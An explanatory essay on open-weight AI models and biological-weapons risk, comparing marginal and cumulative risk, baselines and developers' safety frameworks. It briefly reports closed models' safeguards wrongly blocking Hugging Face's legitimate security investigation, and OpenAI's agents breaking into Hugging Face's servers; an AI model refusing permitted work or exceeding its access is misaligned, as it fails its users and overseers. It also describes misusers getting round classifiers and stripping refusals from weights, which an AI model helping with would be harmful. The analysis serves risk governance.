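# Open-Weight AI Models and Biological Risk: Whether Small Increases Add Up

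## What open weights, biological uplift and marginal risk mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models. Before a release, developers weigh several dangers, and one of the gravest is that the model might help someone build a biological weapon. Estimating that danger requires some biology, a good deal of testing and a choice of what to compare the new model with. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about that choice.

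Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training data and training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source". They describe a scale of access. Near the closed end, people can use a model only through a chat application. Further along, they can send it requests from their own software through an API, a channel to the developer's servers. In both cases the model runs on machines the developer controls, but once people can download the weights, it can run on anyone's machines.

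Developers have good reasons to release a model's weights. Researchers can study the model's internals, hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. Withholding weights for safety means losing these benefits.

### The three controls a developer loses

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, enforce refusals of dangerous requests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Publishing the model's weights weakens or ends these controls.

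Monitoring is the first safeguard lost when a model's weights are released. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows some of what monitoring can catch on a closed model. It describes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. One investigation began in May 2026, after an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute genetically enhance a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their locations, because Anthropic does not sell to their countries. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models.

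The safeguards worked unevenly in the remaining cases. A researcher planning bird flu experiments could get answers only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers protected the stronger ones, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. The classifier did little to impede two projects on toxins because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists working on novel compounds with plausible medical uses. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or that the cases are signs of an imminent attack. It is also reporting on its own defences and can count only the cases they detected.

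Still, every step of the response depended on prompts passing through servers that Anthropic controls. CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with open-weight models. If the same scientists had run one on their own hardware, no classifier would have seen the grant application and there would have been no account to close. Some oversight can remain, because many people use open models through a cloud company that may keep logs, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog explainer for policy readers, also notes. But someone with something to hide can avoid such services.

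Releasing a model's weights also stops the developer from enforcing refusals. A developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests and, if it hosts the model, adds classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies of the model run elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by further training or by editing the weights directly. Few users need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which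 is slang for a model with its refusals removed. That count doesn't measure how capable those models are, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need computing power and expertise that most individuals lack.

Refusals in closed models also fail, because users regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the training. The developer of a closed model can then fix the problem for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it.

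Recall is the one control that nobody has found a way to restore after a developer releases a model's weights. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private machines. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never reverse the release. A developer can therefore correct a mistaken judgement about a closed model once someone notices it, whereas a judgement about an open model has to hold up against everything people later learn to do with it.

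### The route to a biological attack

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reported no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown path to a biological weapon. On that evidence, the danger is that AI could make steps on a known path easier.

The path has roughly six stages, though writers divide it differently: forming the intent, planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, production, and release. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests as following five stages, from "ideation" to "release". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses eight, including choosing a target and evading defences. Both schemes start with a person who has already decided to attack, so tests built on them cannot show how many such people there are.

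The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Biological training and the desire to commit mass murder rarely occur in the same person. A language model is unlikely to change what biologists want, but the worry is that it gives people who already have the motive some of the skill they lack.

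A model can help most with planning, because it gathers scattered information, puts it in order and answers follow-up questions, which a search engine does poorly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) places the help from language models mainly in the first stage of its own six-stage chain and in the informational part of the third, which includes enhancing the agent. Obtaining materials is a different kind of problem, because equipment costs money, the law restricts dangerous agents, and some synthetic DNA companies check customers' orders.

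Laboratory work is the contested stage. Much of it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical sense, normally acquired at the bench, of why a procedure failed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, so some of this knowledge can evidently be put into words. A novice may still be unable to act on written advice, or to repeat the work reliably and in quantity, as production requires.

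The release of a biological agent gets less attention than it should. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway with it, killing 14 people. The cult dispersed the sarin badly, and competent dispersal could have killed hundreds. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but dispersal matters in biological attacks too. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most AI evaluations examine.

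An attacker must get through every stage, so the value of help depends on which stage it improves. Suppose the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a person already has a 90% chance of managing the planning, perfect planning advice raises the overall chance by only a ninth. If the same person has a 2% chance of managing the laboratory work, advice that raises it to 4% doubles the overall chance. A model can therefore score very well on biological questions and add little danger, or add a good deal by helping modestly with the hardest stage.

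Biological design tools are another kind of AI in this field. They learn from biological data rather than mainly from text, and can predict the structure of proteins or propose new ones. They affect what an expert could make more than whether a novice could make anything, although AI agents that operate the tools for a user are starting to blur that distinction.

### Uplift, marginal risk and baselines

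Biological uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a biological task when they use an AI model instead of the other resources available. It depends on who the person is and which resources the model is compared with. The same model may give a lot of uplift to a novice, meaning someone without laboratory training in biology, but almost none to a virologist. It may also be far more helpful than a library but hardly more helpful than last year's model.

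Risk is a wider notion, because it takes in how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow. Absolute risk is the total that exists once a model is released, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world that the model is compared with. Marginal risk can in principle be negative, if a model helps people who make vaccines and detect outbreaks more than it helps attackers. The definition in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for this.

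Marginal risk then depends on the second term, the baseline. A fixed baseline stays at one date, for instance the tools available in 2023. A moving baseline includes every model already released, so it rises with each release. Developers have not settled on either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

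A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory exercise with the tools available in 2023. Five developers then publish open models one after another, each slightly better than the last.

| Best tools available | Novices who succeed, of 100 | Gain over the moving baseline | Gain over the fixed baseline (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 10 | – | – |
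| First model | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Second model | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Third model | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth model | 26 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth model | 30 | 4 | 20 |

Suppose everyone has agreed to withhold any model that adds more than 5. The fifth model adds 4 against the moving baseline, so it passes. Against the fixed baseline the figure is 20, four times the limit, and the success rate has tripled. The model is the same in both columns. Its developer can correctly say that if it were withheld, 26 novices would still succeed with the fourth model. A critic can reply, also correctly, that the limit applied to the moving baseline would have blocked none of the models while the number of successful novices rose from 10 to 30.

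The moving-baseline column shows the effect of one developer's decision, while the fixed-baseline column shows the effect of the whole series, which is what cumulative risk means. Neither column measures risk yet, because the exercise covers only one stage of the chain and few of the extra 20 novices would want to harm anyone.

### How researchers look for uplift

Question tests are the easiest evidence to gather. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wrote long-form questions on all five of its stages with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents. It had another AI model grade the answers, after checking that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's. Such tests measure what a model can put into words. In tests of AI agents, researchers give the model software tools and a goal, then record whether it completes a task of many steps. In expert review, specialists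 read a model's output or work alongside the model and judge whether the help would matter in practice. This draws on experience that can't be written into an answer key, but the result also depends on who the specialists are.

Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift as it is defined. Researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how well each performs a task. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because law, treaties and the danger of publishing the results rule out the real task. These trials are slow and expensive, and their results so far are mixed. Newer models have often overtaken the tested ones by the time the results appear.

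Defenders of marginal assessment argue that if a model adds almost nothing to what anyone can already download, withholding it gives up its benefits without making anyone safer. Critics argue that under a rule based only on the risk each new model adds, a series of small increases can pass even if nobody would have approved the total.

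## The case for judging a release by what it adds

The marginal test began as an objection to evidence about the risks of open-weight models. In 2023 researchers reported that these models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Defenders of open models pointed out that the same information was on the internet. If so, the researchers had not shown that the models made anyone more dangerous.

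### How the test entered US policy

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this complaint into a procedure. The 25 authors included academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that release or host open models. They adapted their method from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

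1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone novice and a state laboratory pose different threats.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them, such as laws on dangerous agents.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk, since defences can improve too, sometimes with the help of the same models.
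6. State the assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may be accurate but cannot show by itself that open models raise the risk. On biology, they cited two early studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the findings apply less well now than the method does.

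The test can count against open models as well as for them. In a preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

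The six steps were not meant to be a complete rule for releases. They give no way to weigh benefits against risks, cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and cannot make developers coordinate.

The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), carried out the work. Most commenters who addressed the method favoured a marginal analysis, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and does not sell AI models.

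In its 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And it had to come from future open models "over and above" those already released.

Under that last condition, the baseline changes over time. Kapoor and colleagues had not specified a baseline, so a researcher could follow their six steps and compare a model with the internet of 2019. NTIA made its choice for a practical reason: nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a restriction works best on models not yet released. Officials should therefore ask what those models would add.

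NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. This seems to conflict with the condition, since a model no more dangerous than its predecessors adds no risk beyond theirs. The two are consistent if they answer different questions. A government may lack good grounds to ban a model when an equally unsafe one is already public, even though the developer still has good reason not to release it. Much of the later argument conflates these two questions.

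NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that are already public, which tells them little about what a future model would add. They might therefore not find evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model until after its release. This puts whichever side has the burden of proof at a disadvantage. GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and it was probably right about the evidence in 2024. Whether that was reason enough not to impose restrictions depends on how bad it would be to discover a model's risks only after its release.

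### The letter of July 2026

Technology companies made the most prominent recent defence of open weights in an open letter dated 24 July 2026. The letter followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies at the launch, and CBS News later counted more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) notes that OpenAI was among the later signatories.

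The signatories urge policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and create competition. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct", but say that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that a model's weaknesses are found sooner when many outsiders can examine it. They want protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer. This is close to the marginal test, with closed models as the baseline, though the signatories never use the term.

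They also don't mention biology. Their security argument is mainly about cyberattacks, where they have a good case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported.

The same argument is weaker for biological weapons. In its advice on protecting the weights of dangerous models, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts the prospect of automated defence against cyberattacks as a reason not to demand the most expensive security. For biological and similar weapons, it cites the difficulty of building defences as a reason a leak could be highly damaging. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

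Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, and he named biological attacks among the dangers. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Neither side was asking for a general ban, so the harder question is how to judge a particular model.

### Why defenders prefer a comparison

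Nobody can estimate the absolute risk of an AI-assisted biological attack with much confidence. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Nuclear engineers can often use records of how often parts have failed, whereas AI developers who put a number on a risk usually rely on expert opinion.

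A simple formula shows how a comparison helps:

absolute risk = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Suppose a new model can affect only the chance that an attempted biological attack succeeds. If tests show that the model does not change this chance, its marginal risk is zero. The developer can reach this conclusion without knowing how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die, which is useful because nobody knows either number.

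But the advantage disappears once the model adds something. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 1.2%, the developer must decide whether the increase matters, and that depends on the same two unknown numbers. The marginal test is therefore most useful when a new model only duplicates an old one, and much less useful for the small improvements that most new models offer.

Defenders also argue that rules should be proportionate. NTIA's stated purpose was to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Williams and colleagues mention a precedent in European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

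The comparison with transport is imperfect because a new open model doesn't replace the old ones, which remain available. A new train usually does replace an old one, so a rule that each must be at least as safe as the last makes the railway safer over time. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

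Defenders want a proportionate response to risk because open models have benefits. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, and that was a modest project by later standards. Open weights spare other developers this expense. They also help scientists, who cannot repeat an experiment once a company has retired the closed model they used, and whose legitimate work is sometimes blocked by a closed model's safety filters. However, Kapoor and colleagues note that many kinds of research also need the training data, and that open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that supply the chips.

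Whether a restriction is worth the loss of these benefits depends on what a misuser would do without the restricted model. If they can download an equally capable open model, withholding a second one does not reduce what they can do.

### How much sooner the harm arrives

Often the equivalent model is not yet public but soon will be. Suppose a developer has an open model ready in January and expects a rival to release one just as capable in April. If the developer holds back, the capability stays out of public hands for three months. The developer is then responsible for the harm of those months, and not for everything people do with such models afterwards:

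added harm = harm per month × months by which the release brings the capability forward

If the capability would cause $10 million in expected harm a month, releasing the model in January adds $30 million, or three months of harm. Blaming the developer for the next ten years of harm would give a figure of $1.2 billion, forty times as much.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If the model is worth $15 million a month to its users, and they would have had an equivalent by April anyway, releasing it three months early adds $45 million of benefit. The net gain is the monthly benefit minus the monthly harm, multiplied by three. The number of months affects how much the decision matters but not which choice is better, so releasing three months early would still be a mistake if the harm were greater than the benefit.

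The first company to publish a strong open model wins attention, and other people build their software around its product. An early release can therefore benefit the developer even when the public would gain from a delay, and that same developer is forecasting what its rival will do. The early months may also be riskier than later ones, because defenders have had less time to prepare.

A more serious objection is that the formula treats the rival's release date as fixed. Suppose five levels of capability would normally reach the public a year apart. At each level, one developer releases its model three months before anyone else would have. Suppose also that each release brings all later ones forward by three months, because other developers learn from it or hurry to respond.

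| Capability level | Month of release without the hurry | Month with the hurry | Months its developer counts | Total months brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 24 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 36 | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 48 | 36 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 60 | 45 | 3 | 15 |

If each level adds $10 million of harm a month, the five developers together count 15 months and $150 million of harm. The series has brought harm forward by 45 months in total, which amounts to $450 million of harm. Each developer correctly counted its effect on its own level but left out its effect on every later level.

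How much this matters depends on how strongly one release affects the next. The signatories of the July letter say that open weights spur competition and innovation, and they defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Competition, innovation and distillation would all bring later models out sooner, which is reason to think the effect is large. But if the supply of chips and the progress of closed models set the pace, rivals' release dates will hardly change and the simple formula is nearly right.

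A defender can accept the objection and still say that one company's restraint would achieve little. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. This is a good argument for a common rule but a weaker one for releasing a model in the meantime, because each release makes the problem slightly worse for whoever has to negotiate that rule.

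### How developers take account of rivals' models

Several companies include a comparison with other models in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The entries below for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from the brief by Williams and colleagues. The OpenAI entry comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google DeepMind entry comes from its framework of April 2026.

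| Developer | Date of the wording | What the developer considers | What this can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's model with dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | The capabilities and safeguards of other public models | Whether it accepts the risk of a deployment, and how well it protects the weights |
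| Anthropic | May 2025 | A rival that has passed, or soon will pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would occur without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
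| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses the threshold |

The companies make this comparison at different points. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make it when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Oddly, under Meta's wording, if two developers each published a model that would let a novice carry out an attack, neither model would count as a critical risk, because the other would still make the attack possible.

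Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal puzzle. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Courts in some countries still hold all the companies liable.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their thresholds fixed and compare a model with its rivals later, when they choose safeguards or judge the remaining risk. For its "High" level in biology, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A model that crosses either threshold stays above it even if rivals catch up. The company must first acknowledge that the model is dangerous and then explain why weaker safeguards are enough. This is better because the cumulative increase in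 risk stays visible even when the company decides to tolerate it.

OpenAI has attached the most conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share evidence that it does. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

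The promise to stay more protective would be hard to keep for an open-weight model. If both companies publish weights and users can strip the safeguards from either model, it is unclear what the extra protection would be.

These clauses have changed quickly. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025, and in May 2026 it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a clause that lets it adjust security when other public models are at least as capable but less well protected. The April 2026 version keeps that clause and adds a lower tier of capability for biological and similar weapons, for which Google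 DeepMind can also take other public models into account.

Anthropic at first allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a broader clause, which it kept in May 2025. It promised that if it ever used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of its policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on it to reverse part of that revision. The institute also lists Meta among the companies with new or updated frameworks, so the wording in the table for both companies is from 2025.

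A company that relies on such a clause has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as the company believes, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think developers often lack the information to do this. A developer may be unsure even about its own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

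Some of this difficulty goes away when the rival's model is open. Anyone can download and test it, and nobody needs to guess at hidden safeguards when users can remove the ones built into the weights. Defenders of the marginal test therefore have a stronger case here than GovAI's general criticism suggests, but it is still hard to show that the total risk stays the same.

### Whether a misuser would simply use another model

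Williams and colleagues argue that if a company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival, the risk of misuse stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They were writing about safeguards in general, and publishing weights is the extreme case of lowering them.

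A misuser may not know that a capable model already exists, or may choose a famous model over a better one. This matters most for novices, who are unlikely to follow releases from little-known laboratories but will probably hear about a new model from OpenAI or Google. However, anyone who searches can easily find a model that does not refuse requests. The condition therefore holds fairly well for a determined person with some technical knowledge, but less well for the novices who would gain most from a model's help.

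Switching from one open model to another is usually easy, since many are on the same sites and run on the same software. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder, and Williams and colleagues mention computing power as one obstacle. A comparison based only on capability leaves out computing power. Suppose the best existing open model needs a rack of servers, and a developer releases one that gets the same test score but runs on a laptop. The new model doesn't raise the best score, but it lets many more people use that capability. A fair comparison would measure what a person with a given budget could do before and after the release.

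The last condition is the hardest to meet, because models have different strengths. For example, an attack might have two stages, planning and laboratory work. Without AI, a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at the planning and a 10% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. Model A, which is already public, raises the first figure to 80%. Model B, which is new, raises the second to 20%.

| Models available | Planning | Laboratory work | Both stages |
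|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A only | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B only | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| A and B | 80% | 20% | 16% |

A person who already has A goes from 8% to 16% when B is released, because they can use both models. The release therefore adds eight percentage points, four times the two points that B's developer estimates by comparing B's 10% with A's 8%.

The figures are invented, but developers can avoid the error in practice by giving testers the best existing models and measuring how much further the testers get when they also have the new one. Microsoft's 2025 wording, which refers to uplift "over and above" the tools already available, fits this kind of test but not a comparison of two models' scores.

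## The case that small increases add up

Giving testers the best existing models along with the new one produces a better estimate of the increase from a single release, but it doesn't show the total increase from a long series of releases. Since 2025, several organisations, including some with a stake in open weights, have warned that small increases can add up to a large one.

### Who makes the argument

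The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a series of models that each add too little to cross a limit on new risk, while the small increases compound over time. It also points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else by publishing a dangerous model. The Forum's members include Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, all of which take other developers' models into account in some form. The Forum sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline too, and leaves open whether developers should keep comparing their models with others already available.

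Four months earlier, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had applied the argument specifically to open weights in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They see some value in comparing a new language model with existing ones. But nobody can withdraw an open model, so it stays in the baseline permanently. They warn of a "slippery slope" in which the overall risk could grow exponentially if developers may always compare an open release with the previous one.

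Each published model raises the moving baseline, so the next developer can go a little further under the same rule. Total risk can therefore rise even if no developer becomes more careless. This gives a reason why one step should lead to the next, which slippery-slope arguments are often criticized for lacking.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to unclear safety policies at AI developers. They distinguish a fixed "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a moving "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which one they used. This makes the total risk hard to follow, because a negligible increase over 2023 means something very different from a negligible increase over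 last month's best model, even though the two findings look alike. Chen and Alaga fear that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it is too high.

Z.AI, a company that publishes open models, also accepts this argument. In a framework that Z.AI helped produce, Tse and colleagues agree that small increases over successive releases can add up to a substantial one, citing the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

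Their framework nevertheless has a moving baseline of its own. It sets the amount of testing by how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. An open model with a given level of ability therefore needs less testing as closed models improve, though it could do as much harm as before. The framework's "red lines" offer some protection because they describe outcomes that are unacceptable however capable closed models become, and developers are supposed to suspend a release that crosses one. But a simplified evaluation is less likely to reveal that a model has crossed a line.

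All these warnings are about what could happen. The total rise in risk depends on how large each increase is and how many there are.

### Why a limit on each release does not limit the total

Let R₀ be the risk before the first release, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the risk after each later one. The marginal risk of release number k, against a moving baseline, is the difference it makes:

mₖ = Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁

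Adding up these differences cancels every intermediate level of risk, which leaves only the first and the last:

Rₙ = R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever the cause of the risk. Now suppose all developers agree that no release may add more than some tolerance, ε. After n releases, the most they can have added is n times the tolerance:

Rₙ ≤ R₀ + nε

The agreement fixes ε but does not restrict n. A tolerance of 5 points allows a total increase of 25 points after five releases and 100 after twenty. To keep the total within some limit L, the developers would have to set the tolerance at (L − R₀) ÷ n, so they would need to know how many models will ever be released, including those from companies that do not exist yet.

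A tolerance set as a percentage is even looser, because each increase applies to a level that earlier releases have already raised. The table shows an illustrative series of twelve releases that each raise the risk by 10%, starting from a risk index of 100.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Added by this release | Allowed by a limit of 10% per release | Allowed by a fixed limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
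| 1 | 110 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 146 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 195 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 214 | 19 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 314 | 29 | Yes | No |

If each release raises the risk by 10% over its previous level, the risk after twelve releases is about 3.1 times what it was at the start. A fixed limit of twice the starting risk would block the eighth release. The twelfth release adds almost three times as much risk as the first, yet its developer can report the same 10% increase.

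A stricter tolerance does not help much if developers respond with smaller, more frequent releases. A tolerance of 5% instead of 10% would have blocked every release in the table. But if the developers split each improvement into two steps of about 4.9% and publish twice as often, all 24 releases pass and the risk still ends at 314. The same is true of a tolerance in points, since 12 steps of 10 and 24 steps of 5 both add up to 120. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, for example when a company moves from yearly to half-yearly releases for commercial reasons.

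The number of developers matters in the same way. If five companies each publish two models a year, and every model raises the risk by 3% over the best one available, the risk grows by 34% in a year and reaches almost two and a half times its starting level in three years. Even a company that kept a running total of its own contributions would count an increase of only about 6% a year, and so would miss most of the growth.

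### How one release loosens the rule for the next

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparison with competitors can weaken safety standards. In the "boiling frog" case, companies each make small concessions that they can reasonably defend, and the concessions add up without attracting attention. The series in the table follows this pattern. Williams and colleagues add that a gradual rise is less likely to cause an immediate public backlash, although researchers or journalists may still notice the trend, particularly if it contributes to a visible incident.

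The other version is a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the whole industry. This can happen quickly. Suppose a cautious developer withholds a model that would add 20 points of risk because its limit is 5. A careless competitor then publishes one that adds 25. If the two models give the same kind of help, the cautious developer's model now adds no further risk, and under a moving baseline the company may publish it too.

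Total risk rises differently in the two cases. In the race to the bottom, the careless developer accounts for nearly the whole rise, and the models that follow may add very little. The lasting damage is to the rule, because every later model starts from a level 25 points higher and any company that kept its original standard would now be at a commercial disadvantage. A limit on marginal risk could have stopped the careless model if its developer had accepted one. In the boiling-frog case, everyone obeys the limit and the total still rises, so this case is a bigger problem for defenders of the marginal test.

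### Small gains at several stages

Increases can also multiply within a single release, because an attacker must get through every stage. Suppose there are five stages and a person has a 50% chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all five is about 3.1%. If a new model raises the chance at each stage by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, the overall chance rises to 5.0%, about 1.6 times (1.1⁵) the starting chance. A second such release would raise it to about 2.6 times the starting chance.

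A developer that tests the five stages separately will find a modest improvement of 10% in each, and could easily describe the overall effect as modest too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that avoids this mistake. Analysts write out a complete scenario and use historical cases, statistics and expert judgement to estimate how each part would go without language models. They then work out how much risk the models add to the whole scenario. Because the baseline is a world without language models, a new release does not raise it.

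The factor of 1.6 assumes that the model helps at every stage, which is generous to the critics. If the model raises the chance of success by a tenth at only two of the five stages, the overall chance rises by 21%.

### Steps too small to measure

In practice, developers have only an estimate of each step's size, not the true size used in the examples so far. A series of small steps can go undetected if each one is smaller than the error in the estimate.

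Suppose each of ten models raises the success rate of novices by 3 percentage points over the model before it, and each developer runs a trial that is accurate to within 5 points. A typical trial gives an estimate of 3 points, with a range from −2 to 8. Because the range includes zero, the developer can accurately report that it found no significant increase. All ten developers could report this while the success rate rose by 30 points in total.

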